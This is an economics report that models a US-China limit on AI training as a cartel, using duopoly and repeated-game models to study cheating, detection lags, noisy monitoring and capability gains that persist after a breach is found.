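# Cartel Collusion with Capacity Accumulation as a Model for Covert AI Training

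## Cartels, secret cheating and limits on AI training

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition, usually by charging more or producing less than each would choose alone. The members profit while everyone complies, but each would profit more by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. Most economic research on this temptation is about secret price cuts. A smaller part covers a harder case, in which the cheating firm builds a plant, acquires a skill or wins customers, and still has them after the others find out.

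The harder case resembles a problem in AI governance. Several proposals would have the United States and China limit the training of the most advanced AI systems. A government that secretly broke such an agreement would gain a trained model, and catching it would not undo the training. The implications of cartel economics for such an agreement are an open question. No published paper appears to fully apply the cartel models of capacity to AI, so extending their results from firms to states is an inference.

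### Cartels and the missing court

The OECD (2025), an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines a "hard core" cartel as an arrangement between actual or potential competitors to agree on prices, rig bids, restrict output or share out markets. All 38 jurisdictions that answered its 2024 survey ban such cartels, even without proof that they harmed the market. Firms can also reach a similar result without talking. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, distinguish explicit collusion, which relies on communication or payments between firms, from tacit collusion, in which each firm watches the others and understands that its profit depends on what they do. Firms are tempted to cheat under both kinds of collusion.

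In 1982 Robert Crandall, who ran American Airlines, telephoned the head of Braniff, a rival on routes out of Dallas–Fort Worth. "Raise your goddam fares twenty percent," Crandall said. "I'll raise mine the next morning." The head of Braniff recorded the call and gave the recording to the US Department of Justice. Asker and Nocke, in *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*, retell the exchange as an unusually plain invitation to collude. If Braniff had accepted and raised its fares, American could have left its own unchanged, and Braniff could not have sued American for breaking the agreement.

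The law not only punishes cartel agreements but also voids them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and makes them "automatically void". As Asker and Nocke put it, "No court will enforce an illegal agreement." A cartel therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means each member must expect to do better by complying than by cheating, given how the others will react.

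Great powers are in the same position for a different reason. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would be lawful, but no court could compel either government to comply. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a game-theoretic study of a US–China pause in AI development, therefore looks for terms that each side would keep voluntarily. Gan takes this standard from the economist Scott Barrett, who argued that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying self-enforcing. States have an advantage over cartels, however, because they can monitor compliance openly. Two governments can publish their agreement, declare their data centres and let inspectors in, whereas a cartel has to watch its members while hiding from the police.

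### What an AI agreement would limit

An agreement of this kind would restrict the development of more capable AI systems but leave the use of existing ones largely unrestricted. It would usually cap the computation in a training run, in which a developer fits a model to data on large numbers of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a cap in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, which would be checked by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or that makes the agreement harder to verify. The 2025 version of the proposal keeps current, safe applications available. Other schemes would halt work at a chosen level of capability for some years and allow training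 only in audited facilities.

No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The United States and China made three commitments on AI in 2026, but none of them caps training. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). By late November Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

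### Two firms and three payoffs

The standard way to quantify the temptation is with a duopoly, a market with two firms. Both firms sell the same good and produce it at no cost. Each chooses how much to make, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Teachers of game theory often use this market. A slightly more general form appears in a course chapter on implicit cartels, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, and in lecture slides, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Repeated games*.

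If the two firms act as a single seller, they choose total output Q to maximize Q(1 − Q). The best total is 1/2, which sells at a price of 1/2 and brings in 1/4. Each firm produces 1/4 of a unit and earns 1/8.

If one firm cheats while the other still produces 1/4, the cheater's profit from output q is q(3/4 − q), which peaks at q = 3/8. The price then drops to 3/8, and the cheater earns 9/64.

Without an agreement, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other makes. If the rival makes r, that output is (1 − r)/2, so both firms are choosing their best output only when each makes 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

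| Situation | Own output | Rival's output | Price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 (0.125) |
| Cheating on a rival who restrains | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 (0.141) |
| Restraining while the rival cheats | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/32 (0.094) |
| Ordinary competition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) |

Both firms earn more by jointly restricting output than by competing, but either can earn still more by cheating while the other keeps to the agreement. The cheat's extra output lowers the price for both sellers, and the cheat considers only its own loss from the lower price. It gains 1/64, while its partner loses twice as much, 1/32.

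Moving from competition to joint restraint raises the price by half, from 1/3 to 1/2. Buyers lose 7/72 in consumer surplus (what they would have been willing to pay, less what they do pay), while the two firms together gain only 2/72. This harm to buyers is why "collusion" is a term of condemnation in competition law. The word carries no such judgement when applied to an AI agreement. Advocates propose AI restraint to reduce a danger that the parties share with everyone else; the 2025 proposal lists human extinction from misaligned systems, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. The danger may not be large enough to justify the limits, and people outside the agreement would wait longer for any benefits of the delayed systems. The comparison with cartels holds whether or not the limits are justified, provided that each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race and is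 tempted to advance secretly while the other holds still.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

If the two firms met only once, both would cheat. Repeated dealing can change this, because cheating today may reduce later profits. The discount factor, δ, measures how much those later profits matter. It is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives one period later, and it lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a unit next period is worth 0.9 now, and a unit in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

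The discount factor can also include the risk that the relationship ends. The Universidad Carlos III de Madrid slides show that if play continues from one period to the next with probability p, firms behave as if their discount factor were pδ. For example, a firm with a factor of 0.95 that sees a 20% chance each period that the market will disappear should act as if its factor were 0.76. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) applies similar reasoning to innovative industries. Firms that expect a breakthrough to drive one of them out of the market give less weight to later retaliation and cheat more readily. Governments that expected advanced AI to settle their rivalry soon would presumably do the same.

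A trigger strategy is a rule to cooperate until a breach is seen, then stop cooperating. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, is the usual source for the idea. In the duopoly, each firm produces 1/4 as long as both have always done so. After any breach, both produce 1/3 forever. The time after a detected breach is called the punishment phase, and in this version the punishment is only ordinary competition.

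Complying earns 1/8 in every period. Cheating earns 9/64 once and 1/9 in every later period. Restraint holds if

(1/8) / (1 − δ) ≥ 9/64 + (δ/9) / (1 − δ).

It is easier to see what is going on by comparing the differences. Cheating brings a single extra 1/64. It then costs 1/8 − 1/9, which is 1/72, in every period from the next one onwards, and that stream of losses is worth (1/72) × δ/(1 − δ) today. The loss is at least as large as the gain when

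δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

We don't need to check longer or more complex breaches, because once the punishment phase begins, 1/3 is already each firm's best reply to the other. That also makes the threat believable. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation of any kind must be severe enough to deter cheating, and the firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out once the breach has happened.

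The 9/17 threshold is specific to this market and this punishment. With more firms, each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose and more to gain by cheating, so the threshold rises. The MIT OpenCourseWare chapter shows that it approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. The same formula gives 4/7 (0.57) for three firms and about 0.75 for ten. If this carries over to states, it is a reason to start with two.

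A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. The same chapter describes a "carrot and stick" rule, under which the firms respond to a breach by flooding the market for one period, which drives the price to zero, and then return to restraint. If a firm refuses to join in the flooding, the firms flood the market again. In the duopoly, this rule lowers the required δ from 9/17 to 1/8. Whether restraint lasts therefore depends a good deal on what the injured side can do after a breach and whether it would do it.

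Firms too impatient to sustain full restraint can still sustain partial restraint. At δ = 0.3, a trigger strategy cannot hold each firm's output at 1/4, but it can hold it at about 0.287, which earns each firm 0.122 instead of the competitive 0.111. A loose cap on AI training might likewise survive between governments that would break a strict one, though we can't work out from the duopoly model how loose it would have to be.

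A high δ does not guarantee restraint. The calculation assumes that each firm sees the other's output accurately after one period. A longer delay or an unreliable signal makes restraint harder to sustain. Even when restraint is possible, two firms that each expect the other to make 1/3 will both make 1/3, however patient they are. Gan similarly finds that in the AI game, a mutual race remains an equilibrium alongside the agreement.

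### Gains that stop and gains that stay

The cheat's extra profit of 1/64 is a flow gain, a benefit that lasts only as long as the cheating. In the classic case, a firm secretly cuts its price and wins extra sales until its rival notices and responds. From then on, both earn 1/9. The cheat keeps the money it has already made, but it enters the punishment phase no stronger than the firm it cheated.

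A stock gain is a benefit that remains after discovery. For example, a firm might secretly build a plant that lets it produce more cheaply than its rival. It still has the plant after discovery, so it faces retaliation with an advantage it did not have before. Ivaldi and colleagues note that irreversible capacity may impede collusion for a related reason, since firms that will not build any more capacity have little left to retaliate with.

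The duopoly can show roughly how much this matters, with one added assumption that is not part of the textbook model. Let the cheat earn 1/9 + s in each period of the punishment phase, where s stands for its lasting advantage, and leave everything else as before. The condition for restraint becomes

δ ≥ 9 / (17 − 576s).

With s = 0, this is the old threshold of 0.53. With s = 1/144, an advantage worth about 6% of ordinary competitive profit, the threshold rises to 0.69. At s = 1/72, or 12.5% of competitive profit, it reaches 1. The cheat then earns as much during its punishment as it did under the agreement, and this trigger strategy fails however patient the firms are. Patience begins to encourage cheating, because a patient firm also puts more value on an advantage that lasts. The assumption is crude, since it fixes the size of s instead of deriving it from costs and capacities, and it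 allows no punishment harsher than ordinary competition.

Secret AI training belongs mainly to the second kind. A training programme leaves behind a capability stock, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does), the methods, the data and the staff's know-how. The cheating side spends most of the money before discovery but can get most of the benefit afterwards. An inspector who shuts down an illegal run stops further progress, but copies of the weights are easy to make and hide, and the researchers still know what worked. This stock can lose value as rivals move ahead. During a pause, however, the compliant side has agreed not to move ahead, so the secret lead would keep much of its value until that side found out and started training again.

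An older reason to doubt such agreements comes from Ivaldi and colleagues, who thought firms were unlikely to collude to hold back research and development. Outsiders can't easily see what a laboratory is doing, results are uncertain, and the work takes a long time to have effects. A limit on AI training is more like an agreement to hold back research than a price agreement. But the largest training runs need large numbers of specialised chips, which are far easier to count than ideas, so Scher and colleagues base much of their verification on those chips.

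## How delay and unreliable signals weaken restraint

The threshold of 9/17 is based on the assumption that a firm sees its rival's output correctly after one period. A firm that cheats would try to stay hidden for longer, and the evidence against it may be ambiguous. Both problems are easier to follow when the gain from cheating is a flow, and that case provides a benchmark for gains that last.

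### A slower response

The detection lag, T, is the number of periods between the start of cheating and the other side's response. With a lag of T, the cheat in the duopoly collects its extra 1/64 in each of T periods, and only then starts to lose 1/72 a period. A longer lag helps the cheat twice, because the gain lasts longer and the loss, coming later, counts for less today. Restraint holds if

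(1/64) × (1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) ≤ (1/72) × δ^T/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^T ≥ 9/17.

This is the old condition with δ^T in place of δ. At δ = 0.95, restraint holds for lags of up to 12 periods. With a lag of 12, the gain from cheating is 0.144 and the loss is 0.150, both in present value. With a lag of 13, the gain is 0.152 and the loss is 0.143, so cheating is worthwhile.

If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, a firm would still comply even if its rival took six years to respond. But if there is a 20% chance each year that the market will disappear, the longest lag it would tolerate falls to one year. Governments that expected AI to settle their rivalry soon would presumably need fast detection too.

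### Inferring a secret price cut

The calculation so far assumes that the other firms always learn after T periods whether a firm has cheated. In practice, a firm that secretly cuts its price will deny it, and customers may invent low offers to see whether other sellers will match them. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats policing a cartel as a problem of information. A secret price cut is worth making only if it wins business, so the other firms can look for customers who have switched sellers.

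Secretly cutting prices for many small customers is risky for a cartel member. If rivals have a 1% chance of discovering each cut, a firm that cuts prices for 100 customers has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that does so for 1,000 will almost certainly be caught. Stigler therefore expected cartels to maintain their prices for small buyers while members cheated on sales to large ones. He also expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every firm can then see what the others charged.

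When buyers are large, a firm has to judge whether a rival is secretly cutting prices from the number of customers it loses, but some customers change suppliers in any market. In Stigler's main test, a firm suspects a rival when its own losses and that rival's gains are both at least one standard deviation above normal. Luck alone would produce this result about 10% of the time. Suppose there are ten sellers and 100 buyers, and 90% of buyers normally stay with their supplier. A secret price-cutter could raise its sales by 5.4% at the expense of any one rival without arousing suspicion, or by about 50% if it took customers from all nine. If the nine rivals pooled their figures, the limit would fall to about 29%.

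Stigler concluded that a cartel with weak enforcement must keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting it. In the duopoly with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a lag of 23 periods rules out full restraint. The partial restraint that remains possible is about the same as with δ = 0.3 and no extra delay.

More observations make the test more reliable. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the cartel's problem to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20 might blame bad luck. Losing 40 out of 100 is more suspicious, and losing 400 out of 1,000 is hard to explain by luck. If a fair die loses 30% of rounds, the chances of doing at least this badly are about 8%, 2% and less than one in a billion, respectively. But a player who waits for 1,000 rounds has by then lost 100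 more than expected with a fair die.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models something Stigler did not work out, the profit a cartel loses when low demand looks like cheating. In the model, firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is low. The firms agree on a trigger price and hold back their output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below the trigger, even because of low demand, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint.

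A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the added risk at least offsets the added profit, no firm cheats. Low demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war. The firms know that low demand was the cause, because each can work out that none of the others had a reason to cheat. They fight the price war anyway, because if they let a low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it.

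In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then spend about a fifth of their time in price wars, although nobody has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In this model, price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

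An example with only two signals shows where the loss comes from. After each period, both firms see either a good signal or a bad one, and a bad one ends cooperation permanently. The probability of a bad signal is b if both firms complied and a higher value, b', if one cheated. Let C, D and P be the payoffs from complying, cheating and punishment, which in the duopoly are 1/8, 9/64 and 1/9.

Let W be the value of cooperation over and above permanent competition. It consists of this period's benefit, C − P, plus the discounted value of still cooperating next period:

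W = (C − P) + δ(1 − b)W, so W = (C − P)/(1 − δ(1 − b)).

Cheating for one period gains D − C and raises the chance of losing W by b' − b. Restraint therefore needs

D − C ≤ δ(b' − b)(C − P)/(1 − δ(1 − b)).

With δ = 0.95 and b = 0.05, an honest pair sees a false alarm once in 20 periods on average, and the gain from cheating is 0.0156. If b' = 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is 0.0609, so restraint holds. If b' = 0.15, the expected loss is only 0.0135 and restraint fails, even though cheating makes a bad signal three times as likely. Restraint holds only if b' is at least about 0.17.

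Even when the agreement holds, false alarms reduce the gain from cooperating rather than competing from 0.278 to 0.142, a loss of about 49%. A milder punishment reduces this loss. At b' = 0.5, the shortest punishment that deters cheating is four periods of competition after each bad signal, which lowers the loss to about 15%.

Greater patience helps only if the signal is reliable enough. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes b'/b ≥ 17/8, so a bad signal must be a little more than twice as likely under cheating as under compliance. Below that ratio, no rule that punishes both firms alike can make them better off than they would be under competition, however patient they are.

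### Why faster reactions can destroy cooperation

Reacting faster always helps firms sustain restraint when they see each other's choices perfectly, because it shortens the lag between a violation and the response, but it can weaken restraint when their information is noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring but different effects under imperfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter period before the players can change their actions, and a shorter delay before they receive information.

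In their model, news arrives in sudden events, and it matters a great deal whether those events are good or bad news. Suppose good news comes once a year on average when everyone complies and once every two years when someone cheats. Then the only sign of cheating is an absence of news. If the players reconsider their actions every day, a day without news has a probability of 99.7% under compliance and 99.9% under cheating. Such a day is almost no evidence of cheating, and punishing it would end cooperation almost at once. In the duopoly, the firms would have to keep their outputs fixed for about a year and a half before an absence of news passed the 17/8 test. Bad news is a much better signal. If incriminating events are ten times as frequent under cheating, an event today is about ten times as likely under cheating as under compliance, however short the period.

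Prices usually move continuously, without such events. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that a duopoly cannot sustain any collusion if noisy information arrives continuously, the firms can respond to it quickly, and the signal depends only on their total output. A long price record may be enough to show whether the firms are colluding, but a firm that can change its output every day has to be deterred every day, based on that day's prices.

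Shorter periods make collusion harder because the gain from cheating in one period falls faster than the chance of a false alarm. If the firms act 100 times as often, the gain falls to a hundredth of its earlier size, but the chance of a false alarm falls only to about a tenth at best. With 100 times as many periods in a year, the firms then have at least ten times as many false alarms. As the periods become shorter still, the resulting price wars use up everything that collusion could earn.

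Sannikov and Skrzypacz work through an example with the same demand as the duopoly here, an interest rate of 10% a year and random price movements. If the firms can change output 100 times a year, their profit is at most 1.5% above the competitive level, compared with 12.5% under full restraint. Acting less often allows more collusion, but if the firms act too rarely, each can cheat for a long time before the other responds, so collusion is greatest at an intermediate frequency.

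Firms can't solve this by agreeing to ignore daily prices and judge each other once a month. After a few days of high prices, a firm could overproduce with little risk of failing the monthly test. After a few days of low prices, each firm would leave it to the other to cut back. Both would foresee this and overproduce from the start. Fines between the firms don't help either, because the price falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduced.

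Changing the information firms receive does help. The cartel in lysine, an amino acid, first tried agreeing on a target price, which failed. Its members then had their trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and a firm that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that the monthly figures let firms identify the cheat and averaged out much of the noise. In their model, an independent survey at fixed intervals or a delay in releasing information can also make collusion possible.

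An AI agreement would probably not meet all three conditions for the result. An inspector looks at one country's data centres at a time, so a suspicious reading points to a particular government, and some evidence, such as a defector's testimony, arrives suddenly. The result applies more closely to an agreement without inspections, in which each government watched a noisy indicator, such as the general pace of AI progress, and could restart training whenever that indicator changed.

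Laboratory evidence that fast reactions undermine collusion is mixed. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had 96 people play a duopoly in which they saw only a noisy price. One group could change output every period, another every two periods and a third every three. In theory, only the middle group could sustain collusion. Overall cooperation rates were 25%, 25% and 21%, and did not differ significantly. Cooperation declined with experience in the fastest and slowest groups but not in the middle one. In the last two of the seven games, the middle group cooperated most, though its lead over the fastest group was not significant.

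The clearer finding is that faster responses stopped helping players cooperate. In an earlier experiment that Bigoni and colleagues cite, where players saw each other's choices perfectly, the median cooperation rate reached 90% when they could respond almost continuously. More generally, Asker and Nocke judge that collusion theory poorly predicts which industries form cartels, so the thresholds in these models indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

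### Waiting for proof when the gain lasts

A side that receives a bad signal can respond at once or wait for more evidence. The two-signal example can show the trade-off, with b still 0.05 and b' still 0.5, if the compliant side responds only after a certain number of bad signals in a row. This version assumes that the cheat carries on regardless of the signals. A cheat that could see them and paused after each bad one would last longer before the other side responded.

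| Bad signals in a row before a response | Average time to catch the cheat | Chance of catching it within five periods | Average time until an honest partner is wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods | 97% | 20 periods |
| 2 | 6 periods | 59% | 420 periods |
| 3 | 14 periods | 25% | 8,420 periods |

If the gain from cheating is a flow, waiting for three bad signals is an attractive rule because it almost eliminates false accusations and, at δ = 0.95, still deters this kind of cheating.

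A stock gain changes the calculation. Suppose one side secretly trains an AI system, and the other, compliant side has a response window of five periods before the advance becomes decisive. Under the three-signal rule, the cheating side has a 75% chance of getting through the window undetected. Responding to the first bad signal cuts that chance to 3%, but an honest partner then faces a false accusation every 20 periods on average.

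The damage from a false accusation is also harder to undo when capability gains last. The firms in Green and Porter's model can fight a price war for ten weeks and then go back to their earlier outputs. If a government responds to a false alarm by restarting its own training, and the other side does the same, both will have more capable systems when they return to the agreement, and stopping training again won't bring those systems back to the level they had agreed to stop at.

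## Capacity that survives detection

In the earlier calculation, we gave the cheat a fixed bonus after discovery without explaining where it comes from or how large it would be. We can derive both when the lasting asset is productive capacity. A firm that can't sell its new plant will probably keep running it after its rival finds out, and the rival then has to choose its own output with that plant already in the market.

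### Why irreversible capital weakens the threat

Irreversible investment is spending on an asset that the owner cannot sell or undo. It could plausibly help a cartel, because a firm that builds too much has to keep paying for it. Feuerstein and Gersbach (2003), in *Is capital a collusion device?*, examine this idea by comparing capital that firms can later shed with capital that they can't. In their model, two firms sell an identical product and choose quantities, as in the duopoly, and they use the trigger strategy in which punishment never ends.

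Irreversibility makes cheating less attractive, because a firm that cheats pays for its extra capital forever. But it also makes the punishment milder, because the firm can build a large capacity before the punishment starts.

The duopoly gives rough figures for both effects, though these figures are not from the article. Suppose each unit of capacity costs c per period and nothing more to run, and that the price minus c equals 1 minus total output. The duopoly profits are then unchanged, but they are now net of the cost of capital. Suppose also that the cheat raises its capacity from 1/4 to 3/8, the capacity it would choose if it cared only about the period before discovery.

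If the cheat can shed capital after discovery, both firms settle at 1/3 and each earns 0.1111 a period. If the cheat is stuck with 3/8, its rival's most profitable output is (1 − 3/8)/2, or 0.3125, and the cheat earns 0.1172. If the rival expanded to 1/3 anyway, the cheat would earn only 0.1094. The unwanted capital alone therefore lowers the cheat's profit by 0.0017, but the rival's smaller expansion raises it by 0.0078, four and a half times as much. In this market, the cheat is better off than under ordinary competition with any permanent capacity between 1/3 and 2/3.

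Feuerstein and Gersbach likewise find that the milder punishment outweighs the lasting cost. In many markets a firm benefits from irreversible capital because its rivals give way. In a cartel every firm has this power, so none can rely on the others not to use it. Feuerstein and Gersbach conclude that the "commitment value of capital is negative for all firms". With irreversible capital, collusion "breaks down for realistic magnitudes of interest rates". By contrast, when capital is reversible and the rival responds after one period, the duopoly's threshold of 9/17 corresponds to an interest rate of 89% per period, so collusion would survive any ordinary rate.

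Fagart's (2011) master's thesis, *Collusion in an investment game*, summarises the article as finding that irreversibility makes collusion easier, when the article concludes the opposite.

### A duopoly with permanent plants

The duopoly can also show how the detection lag matters when capacity is permanent. The version below is this report's own extension of the textbook market.

Both firms start with a capacity of 1/4, the level that maximizes their joint profit. One of them secretly expands its capacity to K. Capacity is permanent, and both firms always use all of it. The innocent firm stays at 1/4 for T periods, then expands to (1 − K)/2, its most profitable output given the cheat's capacity. Neither firm changes its capacity after that. T includes the time the innocent firm needs both to discover the cheating and to build, so if discovery takes four periods and building takes six, T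 is ten.

Let w = δ^T. This is the share of the total present value of all periods that falls after the response, so w is close to 1 when the response is fast and close to 0 when it is slow. Averaged over time with these weights, the cheat's profit per period is

(1 − w) × K(3/4 − K) + w × K(1 − K)/2.

The first term is its profit while the innocent firm still makes 1/4. The second is its profit afterwards. The best secret build is

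K = (3 − w)/(8 − 4w),

and it earns the cheat more than the 1/8 from complying by

(1 − w)²/(32(2 − w)).

This gain is positive whenever w is below 1, which is true for any lag of at least one period and any δ below 1. Full restraint therefore fails no matter how patient the firms are.

At δ = 0.95 and a lag of ten periods, w is about 0.6 and the cheat builds 0.428.

| | Cheat's profit per period | Innocent firm's profit per period |
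|---|---|---|
| Under the agreement | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| During the ten periods of secret cheating | 0.138 | 0.080 |
| After the innocent firm responds | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| Ordinary competition, for comparison | 0.111 | 0.111 |

When the gain was a flow, a lag of ten periods was short enough for full restraint, because the cheat's profit fell to 0.111 once its rival responded. When capacity survives detection, it falls only to 0.122, about 2% less than the cheat earned by complying. The innocent firm, even after responding, earns 26% less than if the two firms had never made an agreement. A firm that foresaw this might refuse to join, even if it had no wish to cheat.

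The firms keep their capacities of 0.428 and 0.286 after discovery, so a new agreement would have to start from there. Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, study firms that can see only their own sales and prices, and find that collusion becomes harder when the largest firm has more capacity or the smallest has less. A breach of this kind would therefore make the agreement harder to restore.

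According to a summary by CCLE (2026), a South African research centre on competition economics, Fagart and Boshoff's simulation of real-world cartel damages also finds that markets may not recover. In their model, the changes made while a cartel restricts capacity can permanently redirect an industry, and prices may stay high after the cartel ends without any further collusion. The usual methods of estimating how much a cartel overcharged its customers can then be wrong by as much as 40%, because they use prices from before or after the cartel as the competitive benchmark.

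### Why patience only just fails

The gain from cheating in the permanent-capacity example can be very small. With a lag of one period at δ = 0.95, it is 0.06% of the profit from complying. The gain is small because a cheat would earn no more than it does under the agreement if its rival responded almost at once. The cheat would build 1/2, the rival would stay at 1/4, and the cheat would earn 1/8, as it does by complying. It would be a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its output before its rival chooses. Since the cheat can still earn 1/8 after discovery, even a short period of extra profit before discovery makes cheating worthwhile.

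This exact tie depends on the demand curve being straight. If the price (still net of capital cost) were 1 minus the square of total output, a cheat would earn more than by complying even if its rival responded at once. The gain would be about 8% if the rival could cut its output, and about 5% if the rival had to keep using its whole plant, as it does here. If the price were 1 minus the square root of total output, the cheat would earn about 5% less than by complying, and sufficiently patient firms could sustain full restraint. So the claim that patience can never be enough does not hold for every market. The more general result is that a permanent plant greatly reduces what the cheat loses when its rival finds out.

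### How much restraint survives

Partial restraint can still hold, as it did between impatient firms. Suppose each firm limits its capacity to k, somewhere between 1/4 and 1/3. A looser limit leaves the cheat less to gain before discovery, since the price is already lower and the innocent firm already larger. Comparing the best secret build with the profit from complying, k(1 − 2k), gives the tightest limit that enforces itself:

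k = (2 − w)/(6 − 2w).

This limit ranges from 1/4 when the rival responds immediately to 1/3, the competitive level, when it never responds. At δ = 0.95 and a lag of ten periods, the limit is about 0.292 per firm, and the firms keep about 75% of the extra profit that full restraint would have earned them over competition. The next table, also at δ = 0.95, compares this with the case in which the cheat's gain stops when its rival responds.

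| Lag in periods | Best secret build against full restraint | Gain from that build, as a share of profit from complying | Tightest limit with permanent capacity | Benefit of cooperation kept with permanent capacity | Benefit kept when the gain is only a flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.488 | 0.06% | 0.256 | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.454 | 1.0% | 0.275 | 91% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.428 | 2.9% | 0.292 | 75% | 100% |
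| 20 | 0.402 | 6.3% | 0.311 | 47% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.384 | 10% | 0.326 | 17% | 41% |

The cheating firm builds the most capacity when it expects a quick response. With a long lag, it earns much of its profit before discovery, so it chooses a plant close to 3/8, the best size for that period. With a short lag, the plant is valuable mainly because it makes the rival expand less, and a bigger plant reduces that expansion more.

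At the limits that hold, a firm earns the same profit by cheating as by complying. The cheat's most profitable capacity is 1 − 2k, and the innocent firm's most profitable reply is to stay at k. The cheat then sells 1 − 2k units at a margin of k, instead of k units at a margin of 1 − 2k. With a limit of 0.292, for example, it would build 0.416 and face no retaliation, but gain nothing. Any small cost of cheating would make complying more profitable, and any small extra benefit would make cheating more profitable.

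The table suggests that how strict an AI agreement can be depends on how quickly each side can respond to a violation. Two governments that would need a long time to detect and answer a secret training run might have to accept a cap loose enough that exceeding it would gain them little. This is an inference from a market for goods, and it assumes that the benefits of AI restraint grow gradually as the cap tightens. If the danger instead appears at a particular level of capability, a cap that allows training above that level may provide no benefit.

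### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the innocent firm does nothing harsher than choose its most profitable output. It could expand further, at some cost to itself, to hurt the cheat. With δ = 0.95 and a lag of ten periods, a single loss of 0.12 to the cheat on discovery, slightly less than one period's profit under the agreement, would cancel the gain from cheating. This leaves open whether the innocent firm could impose such a loss on a larger rival, and whether it would want to.

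The innocent firm also holds no capacity in reserve. *Competition and Collusion with Strategic Inventories*, by Ashfaq, Toxvaerd and Wei, studies firms that store inputs for production. Larger stocks make it easier for a firm to cheat but also easier for its rivals to punish cheating, so they can either help or hinder collusion. In the example, permanent capacity makes restraint harder to sustain partly because only the cheating firm has built any.

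Full use of capacity is another strong assumption. Once the cheat has paid for its plant, it will use all of it only if that earns more than leaving some idle. In the ten-period case, full use earns more if the cost of capital is at least a third of the price after discovery. If capacity cost less than this to build, or too much to run, the cheat would leave part of the plant idle, and the innocent firm would expect this and expand further. If capacity cost nothing to build, both firms would end up producing 1/3 each, and the cheat would have no lasting advantage.

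Partial restraint depends on the cheat building only once. A cheat that knew exactly when the response would come could run a smaller plant during the lag and enlarge it just before the response. It would then gain (1 − w)(1 − 3k)²/4 on average per period, which is positive for every limit below 1/3, so no restraint would be sustainable. This strategy requires good timing, and the innocent firm must see the enlarged plant before it decides how much to build. If the innocent firm's information is out of date, it will build more than the cheat wants. Still, the limits in the table are optimistic when a cheat can predict how much time it has.

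### When the advantage wears off

Depreciation, the rate at which a stock loses value, can restore full restraint. Suppose the cheating firm has its full advantage until the innocent firm responds, and the advantage then survives each later period with probability v. Once it is gone, the firms compete on equal terms and each earns 1/9 per period.

The longer the advantage lasts, the less time the cheat spends in ordinary competition. Measured in present value, the advantage covers a share of the time after the response equal to

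(1 − δ)/(1 − δv).

If v = 1, the share is 100%, as with a permanent plant. If v = 0.93 and δ = 0.95, the share is about 43%, and the cheat faces ordinary competition for the other 57%.

At δ = 0.95 and a lag of ten periods, full restraint holds only if v is below about 0.93, which means the advantage lasts less than about 14 periods on average. This limit depends heavily on the lag. With a lag of five periods, it is more than 100 periods. With a lag of twelve, the longest at which full restraint held for a flow gain, it is only about two.

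Sufficiently patient firms can sustain full restraint whenever the advantage is temporary, but no value of δ is high enough if it is permanent. More patient firms care less about a temporary advantage and more about the competition that follows it. With a lag of ten periods, full restraint requires a δ of about 0.96 if the advantage lasts 50 periods on average, and about 0.97 if it lasts 200.

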